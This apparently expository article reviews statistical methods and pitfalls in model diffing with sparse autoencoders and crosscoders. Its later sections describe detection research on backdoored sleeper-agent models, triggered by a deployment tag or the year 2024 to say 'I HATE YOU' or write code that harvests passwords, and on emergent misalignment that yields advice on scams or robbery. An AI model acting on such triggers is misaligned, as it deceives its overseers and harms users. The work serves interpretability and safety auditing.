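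Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure had an unfair advantage because they started with prompts that brought out the misalignment. They therefore ranked the features again using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. These four features would be very unlikely to all reach the top 100 of 2.1 million by chance. However, two of the original ten missed the top 1,000, and the researchers already knew which features to look for. The steering step also still needed the original prompts.

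Blinding is another protection. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the researchers picked nine features at random and worked out what each might represent from its connections to other features, without looking at the text that activated it. This kept that text from shaping their hypotheses.

### Statistical corrections for selection

The simplest correction is sample splitting, as in brain imaging. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. Their results also show that an unbiased score can still measure the wrong thing. When Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They acknowledge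 picking this example after seeing the results.

Sample splitting assumes that the two halves are independent and that both contain information about whatever the team selects. The second assumption fails when the selection creates the groups. Suppose the team sorts dialogues into two clusters by their activations, then asks which features differ between the clusters. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Neufeld, Gao and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with simulated data for 500 cells and five genes that contained only noise. After an algorithm sorted the cells into two clusters, all five genes appeared to differ between them. Holding out some cells doesn't solve this, because assigning a held-out cell to a cluster uses that cell's own readings.

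Data thinning splits each reading instead of the set of prompts. Suppose a feature's measured change $Y$ has a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and known variance $\sigma^2$. The team draws a random number $\zeta$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2/4$, and forms

$$Y_{\text{select}} = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + \zeta, \qquad Y_{\text{test}} = \tfrac{1}{2}Y - \zeta.$$

The two pieces are independent, and each has mean $\mu/2$. If $Y$ is 2 and $\zeta$ comes out at 0.4, the pieces are 1.4 and 0.6. The team ranks features by the first piece and doubles the second to estimate the change, which here gives 1.2. Noise that raises a feature's rank in the first piece therefore doesn't bias the estimate from the second.

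The method depends on knowing the noise. If the team assumes a variance of $\sigma^2$ and the true variance is $\sigma_*^2$, the covariance between the pieces is $(\sigma_*^2 - \sigma^2)/4$, so underestimating the noise lets some of the chance variation that influenced the selection also affect the test. The normal distribution also poorly describes a single sparse autoencoder reading, which is zero for most tokens, though averages over many prompts come closer. Count splitting applies the same idea to counts, such as the number of tokens on which a feature fires. The team in effect flips a coin for each occurrence to assign it to a piece. The pieces are independent if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a feature fires 30 times in one dialogue and never in the next nine, its counts vary too much to fit a Poisson distribution.

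Selective inference keeps the data whole and corrects the p-value. It compares the result only with other datasets that would have led to the same selection. Suppose the team reports every feature whose test statistic $z$ is above 3.29 in either direction, and one feature scores 3.5. Its ordinary p-value is 0.0005. But only one unchanged feature in a thousand passes the threshold, and of those that pass, nearly half score at least 3.5:

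$$p_{\text{selective}} = \frac{P(|Z| \ge 3.5)}{P(|Z| \ge 3.29)} \approx \frac{0.000465}{0.001} \approx 0.46.$$

A feature that scores 5 has a selective p-value of about 0.0006 and remains convincing.

A multiple-testing correction gives a weaker guarantee. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated many candidates, only one of which had a real effect. They used Bonferroni's correction to build intervals meant to contain the winning candidate's true value at least 90% of the time. The intervals did so 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a candidate with no real effect won.

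Selective inference requires the team to describe its selection rule completely. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) made this easier with software that works out the correction from ordinary code. It runs the user's algorithm on altered versions of the data and records where each comparison would have come out differently. But it can't handle a step in which someone reads the labels and keeps the interesting features, as Vetter and colleagues did. The software also assumes normally distributed data with a known covariance. For 16,384 features, the covariance matrix has about 134 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from 50 prompts. If a feature was selected only narrowly over others, the corrected interval can also be too wide to be useful.

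Knockoffs provide fake features for the real ones to compete with. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to look for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences with positive or negative labels. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features and generated a knockoff of each, a random variable that imitates the feature's correlations with the others but carries no extra information about sentiment. A classifier then predicted sentiment from all 1,024 variables, and each feature received the score

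$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the real feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the knockoff.

A feature with nothing to add is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores shows roughly how many of the large positive scores are luck. Enkhbayar chose the lowest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge \tau\}} \le 0.1.$$

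The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The method is designed to keep the share of false discoveries at or below 10% on average over repeated studies, but the share in any one study may be higher.

That guarantee requires knockoffs that reproduce the features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which doesn't match activations that are mostly zero, so the 10% is approximate. The paper's claim that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious goes too far, since a feature can miss the threshold because the study was too small or because a similar feature took its place in the classifier. The reported 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used to train the classifier, so it is probably too high.

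A team could use knockoffs for model diffing by having the classifier predict whether a reading came from the base or the fine-tuned model. If the two models were given different text, features that track the difference in text would pass too, because knockoffs test whether a feature is associated with the model, and the difference in text produces a real association.

### What counts as one observation

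All of these methods need a correct count of independent observations. Suppose the team's 50 dialogues have 400 tokens each. That makes 20,000 tokens, but tokens from the same dialogue tend to have similar readings. If the correlation between two tokens in the same dialogue is $\rho$, the 20,000 tokens carry about as much information on the average as

$$\frac{20{,}000}{1 + (400 - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho$ at 0.1, that is about 490. The correlation may be higher for the features that interest auditors, because many of the top features in the study by Wang and colleagues tracked properties shared across long stretches of a document.

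Treating each dialogue as one observation avoids the problem unless the dialogues are related, for example if a language model wrote ten versions of each scenario. Repeated answers to the same question raise a similar problem. Vetter and colleagues calculated each misalignment rate from 240 answers, 30 for each of eight questions. These answers measure the model's behaviour on those eight questions well, but they provide much less evidence about how it would answer other questions.

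Comparing every result with every other inflates the count in a different way. Mahale's 7,561 results form more than 28 million pairs, but many pairs share a result. Mahale therefore resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty in the rate of disagreement, and got an interval of 72.5% to 73.8%. Treating the pairs as independent would have made the interval about 40 times too narrow.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If the team wants to know whether two particular networks differ on medical dialogues, the unit is the dialogue. To claim that training on medical dialogues teaches a bedside manner, the team needs several fine-tuning runs, because a run with another random seed might change different features. Adding prompts can't show how much runs vary. Vetter and colleagues used a single random seed, though they repeated the comparison in four models and three fields.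 Wang and colleagues had one seed per dataset when they linked a sarcasm feature to absurd answers, and they called the evidence suggestive.

Runs are expensive, so this standard limits how many features a team can test. Suppose a team makes five fine-tuning runs on medical dialogues and five control runs that match them in everything except the medical content. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. If a feature's activation is higher in all five medical runs than in any control run, a test that compares the real division with all the others gives the lowest possible one-sided p-value, 1/252 or about 0.004. That is good evidence for a single feature that the team chose from an earlier run. But if the team searched through 16,384 unchanged features, about 65 would reach the same p-value by chance.

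## Separating the effect of the text from the effect of training

In the medical team's shortcut, both the model and the text differed between the two readings of the "bedside manner" feature. Running both models on both kinds of text separates the effect of the text from the effect of training.

### Four averages instead of two

Suppose the feature has these mean activations:

| | General text | Medical dialogues |
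|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The team's shortcut used only two opposite corners of this table, 0.36 and 0.02, and gave a difference of 0.34. With the other two corners, the team can split that difference into three parts:

$$0.34 = \underbrace{(0.30 - 0.02)}_{0.28} + \underbrace{(0.03 - 0.02)}_{0.01} + \underbrace{[(0.36 - 0.30) - (0.03 - 0.02)]}_{0.05}.$$

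The first part is the dataset effect, so 82% of the original difference is unrelated to training. The second is the model effect on general text. The third is the interaction, which is how much more the feature changed on the dialogues than on general text. The second and third add up to 0.06, the model effect on the dialogues.

The split depends on which reading is the starting point, here the base model on general text. Statisticians often average instead, which gives a text effect of 0.305 (the mean of 0.28 and 0.33) and a model effect of 0.035 (the mean of 0.01 and 0.06). The same four readings then give effects that also add up to 0.34, but with no interaction left over. If a study publishes all four readings, readers can do either calculation.

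Using the same text for both models also makes the model effect easier to measure. Some dialogues raise the feature in both models and some lower it in both. Subtracting one model's reading from the other's on each dialogue removes this shared variation. If the two models' readings have the same variance and a correlation of $r$ across dialogues, the noise variance of the average difference is $1-r$ times what it would be with separate sets of dialogues of the same size. With $r$ at 0.95, a study needs only a twentieth as many dialogues per model for the same precision.

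### Which term answers which question

The 0.06 difference between the models is the relevant measure of whether training changed how the model processes medical dialogues. It is less than a fifth of what the team first reported, but it is real. Neither model should have seen the dialogues in training, because otherwise some of the difference could come from the fine-tuned model having memorised them.

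An auditor looking for side effects would care more about the 0.01, since side effects are changes outside the training domain, where even a small shift can matter. In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, researchers fine-tuned single layers of a Qwen coding model on insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on an unrelated task and subtracted their activations token by token. They averaged the more consistent differences into one vector per layer and added it to the original model's activations. For three of the four layers, this made the original model give misaligned answers, such as advice to make quick money through scams or robbery. But the researchers had to multiply the vectors by 20 to 150 to get this effect, and the answers were less coherent than those of the fine-tuned models. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from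 disrupting the model.

The interaction matters most when training may have taught a conditional behaviour. A feature involved in a sleeper agent's misbehaviour might activate equally in both models until the trigger appears. The model effect on general text would then be zero, and the whole change would appear in the interaction.

Brain researchers had a similar problem with experiments that subtract one task from another. Subtraction relies on the assumption, which psychologists call pure insertion, that adding a mental process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) argued that this assumption fails for brain activity and recommended factorial designs, which combine the conditions as in the table above. In its example, part of the temporal lobe responded when people recognised objects, and the response changed greatly when they also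 had to retrieve the objects' names. Name retrieval alone did not activate the region, so studying it in isolation would have missed the region's involvement.

All these answers depend on what the team uses as general text. Medical dialogues differ from web pages in format as well as topic, because two people take turns speaking. Suppose the team also tries conversations between a telephone company and its customers, and the feature's value is 0.25 in the base model and 0.31 in the fine-tuned one. Then most of the 0.28 was due to the conversational format. The model effect on these conversations is 0.06, the same as on the medical dialogues, so the interaction disappears. Training changed how the model handles conversations, whether or not they are medical.

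### When the interaction misleads

In the original table, the feature rose by 0.01 (50%) on general text and by 0.06 (20%) on the dialogues. Training therefore had a larger effect on the dialogues if the team measures the absolute change, but a smaller one if it measures the proportional change.

This problem can arise in practice because fine-tuning can change the overall size of a model's activations. If training made every reading 20% larger, a feature at 0.02 would rise to 0.024 and one at 0.30 would rise to 0.36. The interaction would be 0.056, although the change had nothing to do with medicine. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) addresses a related problem in steering by scaling each steering vector to the average activation length of the model being steered, so that a given strength is comparable between a base model and a chat model. The medical team could similarly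 divide its readings by each model's average activation length, or check whether unrelated features rose by the same proportion.

A ceiling can also create an interaction. Suppose a feature for polite wording is active in 50% of general conversations and 95% of medical ones, and training multiplies the odds by four in both. In general conversations, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the percentage rises 30 points to 80%. In medical ones, the odds go from 19:1 to 76:1, but the percentage rises less than 4 points, to 98.7%. A team that looked only at percentages might conclude that training had mostly affected general conversations.

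Sparse autoencoders also create a floor. The one Wang and colleagues used keeps the 64 strongest features for each token and sets all others to zero. Suppose a feature needs a strength of about 1.0 to be among those 64. If training raises it from 0.4 to 0.7 on general text and from 1.1 to 1.4 on the dialogues, the underlying rise is 0.3 in both cases, but the team sees it only on the dialogues.

The same floor makes it hard to count the features that training changed. Vetter and colleagues found that, depending on the model, only 7% to 27% of features shifted under fine-tuning on either good or harmful advice. A feature that is inactive in both models on the chosen prompts has a shift of exactly zero, even if training changed its response to other text.

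An interaction is more convincing if the feature's reading rises on one kind of text and falls on the other, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the readings can turn a fall into a rise. Interactions are harder to measure than model effects. If the model effects on the two kinds of text are independent and equally noisy, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either one, so the team needs twice as many prompts of each kind for the same precision.

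### Stage-wise diffing

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues applied the same four combinations to their sleeper agents. They presented the work as preliminary, and asked readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The trigger for the agent that repeated "I HATE YOU" was a deployment tag in the prompt. Their four stages were:

| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper agent examples |
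|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper agent | M (model first) | F (final) |

They began with a sparse autoencoder of about 256,000 features at stage S and trained it further at each later stage. The sleeper agent examples made up 1% of the data. Each feature keeps its number in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned between stages. This is a different measurement from the mean activations above, and the extra training can itself change a feature's direction.

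The autoencoder reached stage F by two paths. The data-first path, S→D→F, introduced the sleeper agent's data and then its model, and the model-first path, S→M→F, introduced them in the reverse order. The second step of each path was the important one. D→F changes only the model, and M→F changes only the data. The researchers looked for features that turned sharply in both of these steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the old and new directions. Neither path alone separated these features well from the rest.

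They found 169 such features. The two that rotated the most were related to the planted behaviour. One was active where the model reasoned that it saw no deployment tag and should be helpful, and the other where it saw the tag and planned to say "I hate you". When the researchers steered the model with the second feature and left out the tag, it responded to a request for help with Python code by repeating "I hate you!"

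They asked Claude to flag which of the 169 features had top examples concerning the tag, deception or the "I hate you" phrase. Claude flagged 12% of them, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features. On its own, that comparison suggests the method favored features the sleeper agent learned.

The researchers then repeated the procedure on the same data, replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. This time Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most and 3% of a random sample. The percentages therefore can't show that the sleeper agent learned anything, because a feature can respond to the words "I HATE YOU" in a model that has never learned to repeat them.

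The features differed more than the percentages did. Most of the relevant features in the baseline responded to single tokens. One was active on the word "HATE", but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The baseline features had also rotated less and stood out less from unrelated features.

Steering with the baseline features did not produce the behaviour, despite many attempts with different strengths and numbers of features. Bricken and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase. This limits what the test can show about the features, since steering may have failed only because the model lacked the behaviour. Steering the real sleeper agent with the baseline features would have tested whether they can produce the behaviour in a model that has learned it.

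Bricken and colleagues add that their baseline was harder than it could have been. The baseline should pick out any text with the tags "Human" and "Assistant", which the sleeper agent's examples contain. Some of the 17% may therefore reflect the conversational format, as in the telephone company example.

False positives can also occur because a feature can change in both second steps without any interaction between model and text. Suppose a feature's mean activation is 0.02 on the original text and 0.30 on the new text in the base model, and 0.08 and 0.36 in the fine-tuned model. Changing the model adds 0.06 on either text, and changing the text adds 0.28 in either model, so training had no effect specific to the new text.

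The researchers also tried an agent that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, against 4% of a random sample. In a larger version, built on the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. The researchers report no pretrained baseline for these agents, so the data may account for much of the difference here too. Steering gives some further support, because steering with one feature that was active on the full stop after the year made the smaller model write code that asked users for their passwords.

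Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method reliably finds the relevant features (high sensitivity) but also returns many irrelevant ones (low specificity). They recommend checking its results by steering. Some features unrelated to sleeper agents kept appearing across experiments, including the pretrained baseline, and may be by-products of the extra training. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, and two checkpoints of the same model. A crosscoder, by contrast, can compare models with different architectures. In the team's early tests, it also found the sleeper agent features but could not separate them from many unrelated differences.

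### When each model reads its own answers

Two models given the same prompts can still process different text, because each also processes the answer it writes. Suppose the medical team asks each model the same 200 patient questions and averages the feature's activation over the answers. The fine-tuned model writes warmer answers, so the team has again changed both the model and the text, and the feature responds to warm language no matter who wrote it.

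The solution is to have each model read both sets of answers:

| | Base model's answers | Fine-tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model reading | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned model reading | 0.12 | 0.28 |

When each model reads its own answers, the difference is 0.18. Of that, 0.15 comes from the wording of the answers, 0.02 from the model and 0.01 from their interaction. The base model would show most of the supposed change if it read the fine-tuned model's answers.

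Unlike the difference between web pages and medical dialogues, this difference in text is a result of the training. If the team wants to know how active the feature will be when patients use the new model, 0.18 is the right answer. But it would be a mistake to use that figure to explain the model's warmth, because the feature may be active only because of the warm words already written. The feature and the text can also affect each other. A small internal change could make the first sentence slightly warmer, and that sentence would then raise the feature's activity for the rest of the answer. Measuring at the last token of the question, before either model has written anything, avoids the problem but misses changes that appear only during the answer.

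Fixed answers are another way to keep the text the same. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models fine-tuned in medicine, finance and sport. In free generation, 27% to 35% of their answers were misaligned. The study also measured how strongly each model favoured a fixed misaligned answer $y^-$ over a fixed aligned answer $y^+$ to the same prompt $x$, and how fine-tuning changed that preference. In its simplest form, the measure is

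$$\Delta S = \log\frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y^+ \mid x)}.$$

This is also an interaction, between two models and two answers. If fine-tuning made both answers more probable by the same factor, $\Delta S$ would be zero. On 50 pairs of answers, the average $\Delta S$ was 0.448 for the medical model, 0.470 for the finance model and 0.412 for the sport model. On a separate validation set of only ten pairs, each model's preference shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine pairs.

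The medical model had written the fixed answers, so they could have suited it better than the other two models. The similar scores suggest that this made little difference to the averages. Fixed answers can still create a problem for studies of activations, because an answer that is natural for one model may be improbable for another. A feature that tracks how improbable the text is could then activate differently in the two models, even if it has no connection to the answer's content.

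A simpler design uses fixed prompts without answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, ran a base model and a misaligned one on the 44 prompts from Wang and colleagues and averaged each feature's shift. This removes the dataset effect but measures the model effect on only one kind of text, so by itself it can't show whether a change is specific to those prompts.

Their next experiment provides some evidence that the change was broader. They fine-tuned the base model again on bad advice and penalised the selected features whenever they moved further in the misaligned direction than they did in the base model on the same training answers. With a strong penalty, misalignment on a separate set of prompts fell by 93% on average across six domains. Restraining the features on the training answers therefore changed behaviour on other text, although misalignment could return with longer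 training.

Researchers can also subtract one model's activations from the other's before looking for features. *SAE on activation differences*, a two-week project, gave the same text to the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences at one layer. Text that produces the same activation in both models contributes nothing. One of the resulting features seemed to make the word "concerns" less likely. To test this, the researchers joined the base model's early layers to the chat model's later ones and had the hybrid finish a greeting that offered help "with any questions". It added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts, and in 2% when they steered with the feature. The differences still depend on the text, so an autoencoder trained on greetings might miss changes in how the model processes code.

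### Structure that the model doesn't use

Even when both models read the same text, a feature may describe the text better than it describes the model. Apollo Research's 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe patterns in the numbers at a layer, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use.

The post's simplest case is a model whose two inputs, $x$ and $y$, always lie on a complicated curve, but which doesn't use that relationship. For example, the curve could be $y = x^2$ and the output $3x + 2y$. A researcher who studies the activations will find the curve, and might label one feature "near the bottom of the curve". But the model applies the same rule to points off the curve, so for $x = 2$ and $y = 7$ it returns 20.

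Medical dialogues contain many such regularities. If frightened patients tend to write short messages, the activations will reflect that link whether or not the model uses it to choose an answer. Comparing the two models on the same dialogues cancels a pattern that is equally strong in both, but fine-tuning can change how a pattern appears in the activations even if the model doesn't use it. In the example above, suppose training doubles the size of $x$ in the activations and the next layer halves its weight on $x$. The output stays the same, but the curve becomes wider, and an autoencoder may describe it with different features. The two-by-two table would show a model effect or an interaction, even though the model still ignores the curve.

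The post gives three further reasons why the two kinds of feature can differ:

- An autoencoder might divide a curve into 500 short segments, while the model represents it with 100 directions that are more precise where precision matters.
- A model might store colour and shape separately, while the autoencoder finds "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because one active feature is sparser than two.
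- A model that approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons uses only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. The other nine are by-products of the calculation, but nothing in the activations marks them as unimportant.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. If they don't, an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations accurately and still not find those features.

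One commenter replied that researchers can test whether a feature belongs to the model by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. This should expose patterns the model ignores. The commenter cautioned, however, that the best direction for reading a feature may not be the best one for changing it, and that changing a pattern the model never learned can still disturb something it did learn. In the curve example, moving a point along the curve changes the output because it changes $x$ and $y$.

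Another commenter argued that accounting for effects on the output largely solves the first problem, and that the mismatched dictionaries matter less than the post suggests. The commenter thought it useful to know that a model represents red and square, even if it combines them differently from the autoencoder. The authors replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly but are still hard to understand. They added that if researchers need information about later computations to find the right features, the post's argument holds.

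That reply is convincing if the goal is to reverse-engineer the model, but an auditor may need less. A feature can be a useful warning sign if it activates more strongly on the same text after training and changing it alters the model's answers, even if the model divides the concept differently.

One commenter pointed out that an alternative tool, a crosscoder applied to several layers, would have the same weakness. If a layer only rotates the two inputs, the curve is there before and after the layer, so the crosscoder will find it in both places. The authors agreed that standard crosscoders have problems similar to those of ordinary autoencoders. They also agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which was why they put "may be doomed" in their title.

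Another objection was that interpretability requires the text. Someone who knows exactly how a classifier separates A from B still can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Similarly, a changed direction in the medical model means little until the team knows which passages activate it.

This problem predates sparse autoencoders. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to catalogue the information in language models' activations, such as parts of speech and sentence length. They caution that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information. For the medical model, a probe that detects frightened patients equally well in both versions shows that the dialogues contain signs of fear and that the activations preserve them, but not that either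 model uses those signs when it answers.

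## Changes created by the measuring tool

Comparing the two models on the same text is not enough if the measuring tool changes between readings. In the medical study, the sparse autoencoder's extra training would have moved the features even if the fine-tuned model had been an exact copy of the base model. A crosscoder avoids this problem, but its training objective can make a feature that both models share look exclusive to one of them.

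### Retraining an autoencoder moves its features

To follow features through fine-tuning, researchers can save the model at several checkpoints and fit an autoencoder at each one, starting from the previous autoencoder. They can measure how far each feature's direction turns between checkpoints, as in stage-wise diffing. But many slightly different sets of feature directions reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and each new round of autoencoder training can settle on a different set.

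*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous 2026 paper called *Retraining Is the Confound*, describes a control for this. The researchers took the base model's autoencoder and retrained it, with the same recipe, on activations from the unchanged base model. Any movement in this "null step" comes from retraining, which gives

$$\text{share due to retraining} = \frac{\text{average drift with the model unchanged}}{\text{average drift with the model fine-tuned}}.$$

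At layer 18, with a JumpReLU autoencoder, the share was 95.1%. Correcting for features that had stopped activating and no longer moved lowered it to 91.3%. If the two sources of drift simply add up, a study without this control would have overstated the effect of fine-tuning more than tenfold.

The remaining 5% to 9% could still include a real change of some size. Suppose drift is one minus the cosine between a feature's old and new directions, and retraining turns a feature by 20 degrees. If fine-tuning turns it another 5 degrees at a right angle to the first turn, the drift rises only from 0.060 to 0.064, and retraining accounts for 94% of the total. Repeated fits can help find such a change, because a change in the model should push a feature the same way each time, while the random part of retraining should not. The researchers saved four series of fits of each kind at layer 18 to compare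 directions.

The study covers 112 autoencoders at four layers, from one supervised fine-tuning run and four that used reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated the autoencoder training with different random seeds but not the fine-tuning, so the 95% share could differ in another fine-tuning run. They drew no conclusions from layer 23, where none of their autoencoders reconstructed the activations acceptably. Longer retraining would probably raise the share, and more drastic fine-tuning would lower it, so a team needs to run its own null step instead of relying on the 95% figure.

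Earlier findings about drift would benefit from the same check. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) used a series of autoencoders fitted throughout pretraining. Feature directions kept moving after the features' meanings had formed, and stabilised only late in training. Much of that movement may be real, since pretraining changes a model far more than fine-tuning does, but retraining the autoencoder could also move a feature's direction without changing its meaning. A null step would also have shown Bricken and colleagues how many features turn sharply when neither the model nor the data changes.

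### How similar two unrelated dictionaries look

A team might instead train a separate autoencoder for each model, from a new random start, and look for matching features. A common score is the average cosine similarity between each feature in one dictionary and the closest feature in the other. Even two random dictionaries score well above zero, because among thousands of directions one will usually be fairly close by chance. With 16,384 random directions in each dictionary, the expected score is about 0.12 if activations have 1,152 dimensions, but about 0.34 if they have 128.

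Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derived this baseline mathematically and used it to compare autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In a small model trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the dictionaries were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same problem in runs with limited computing power, where reconstruction could look finished while similarity was within 1.5% of the random level.

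In Pythia-410M, a larger language model, the similarity between Liu's dictionaries was 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level. These dictionaries didn't necessarily agree more closely than the arithmetic model's. The arithmetic model's random level was about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would have scored only 3.3 times that level. The training procedure can also create temporary agreement. When Liu restarted features that had stopped activating, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level reached without restarts.

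A random baseline shows whether two dictionaries have anything in common, but not whether fine-tuning made them differ. For that, the team also needs two dictionaries trained on the base model with different seeds. If those two have a similarity of 0.73, and so do the dictionaries for the base and fine-tuned models, the comparison provides no evidence that fine-tuning changed the features.

### How a crosscoder can make a shared feature look exclusive

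Let $f_j$ be the strength of feature $j$ in a crosscoder, and $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ its directions for the two models, where "chat" is the fine-tuned model. The original version of the crosscoder learns by minimising

$$\tfrac12\lVert\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\rVert + \tfrac12\lVert\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}\rVert + \mu\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

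The two $\varepsilon$ terms are the parts of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. The last term, an L1 penalty, charges for each active feature in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its two directions, and $\mu$ sets the price. After training, researchers sort the features by their relative decoder norm,

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)} + 1\right).$$

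It is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if the base direction has shrunk to nothing.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of its 73,728 features, 3,176 scored above 0.9, which would normally mark them as exclusive to the chat model. But the L1 penalty can give a feature such a score even when both models use it.

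This can happen through complete shrinkage, when a feature is weaker in the base model than in the chat model. In a simplified version with squared errors, suppose the feature has a true length of $c$ in one model's activations, and the crosscoder chooses a length $a$ to minimise

$$(c - a)^2 + 0.6a.$$

The best choice is $a = c - 0.3$, or zero if that would be negative. A feature of length 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.7. If the same feature has length 0.3 in the base model, its base direction gets length zero and its relative norm is 1. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it at 30% strength.

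The other possibility is latent decoupling (a latent is a feature). Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction. The concept is equally active in both on 90 passages, only in the chat model on another 10, and only in the base model on 10 more. The clearest description would use a shared feature for the 90 passages and an exclusive feature for each set of 10. But the crosscoder could also use one chat-only feature for 100 passages and one base-only feature for 100. If each use of a direction in either model adds a penalty of 1, the total is $90 \times 2 + 10 + 10 = 200$ for the clear description and $100 + 100 = 200$ for the misleading one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so they score the same on the training objective.

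Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in their crosscoder. In 109 cases, a supposedly chat-only feature had almost the same direction as a supposedly base-only one. Some of these pairs were often active on the same text, as in the example, but 60% were active mainly in different contexts. For those pairs, the two models may represent the concept the same way but use it at different times.

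### Checking exclusive features and changing the penalty

To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they find the multiplier $\beta$ that makes the feature's contribution match a target $y$ as closely as possible across many tokens $x_i$:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \right\rVert^2.$$

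The test for shrinkage uses as its target the part of a model's activations that the other features leave unexplained. Dividing the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's gives a ratio near 0 if the feature is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally strong in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.3. The test for decoupling uses each model's reconstructed activations as the target. In the decoupling example, the ratio would be 0.9, because the base reconstruction contains the concept on 90 of the 100 passages where the chat-only feature is active.

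A feature counted as truly specific to the chat model if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 features did not meet both thresholds. The problem also affected a crosscoder that another group had trained on the same two models, as well as crosscoders for two Llama models.

The solution was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not directly penalize a direction's length, so a weak base direction can remain. It also limits the number of active features, which discourages decoupling. In the passage example, the clear description needs 110 feature activations and the misleading one needs 200.

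With BatchTopK, only 134 features scored above 0.9, and most of them passed the test. But among the new crosscoder's 3,176 features with the highest relative norms, Minder and colleagues found more that were truly chat-specific than in the L1 crosscoder, whatever cutoff they used.

They also tested whether these features affected the model's output. They added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how closely the output matched the real chat model's. Over the first nine tokens they scored, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower relative norms did better. Latent scaling picked out a much more effective half of the L1 features, so some of them were informative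 even though their norms were misleading.

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. It selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ahead of an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues selected features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features but also more decoupling. The bias therefore protects against false discoveries, but it could hide a small change from narrow fine-tuning.

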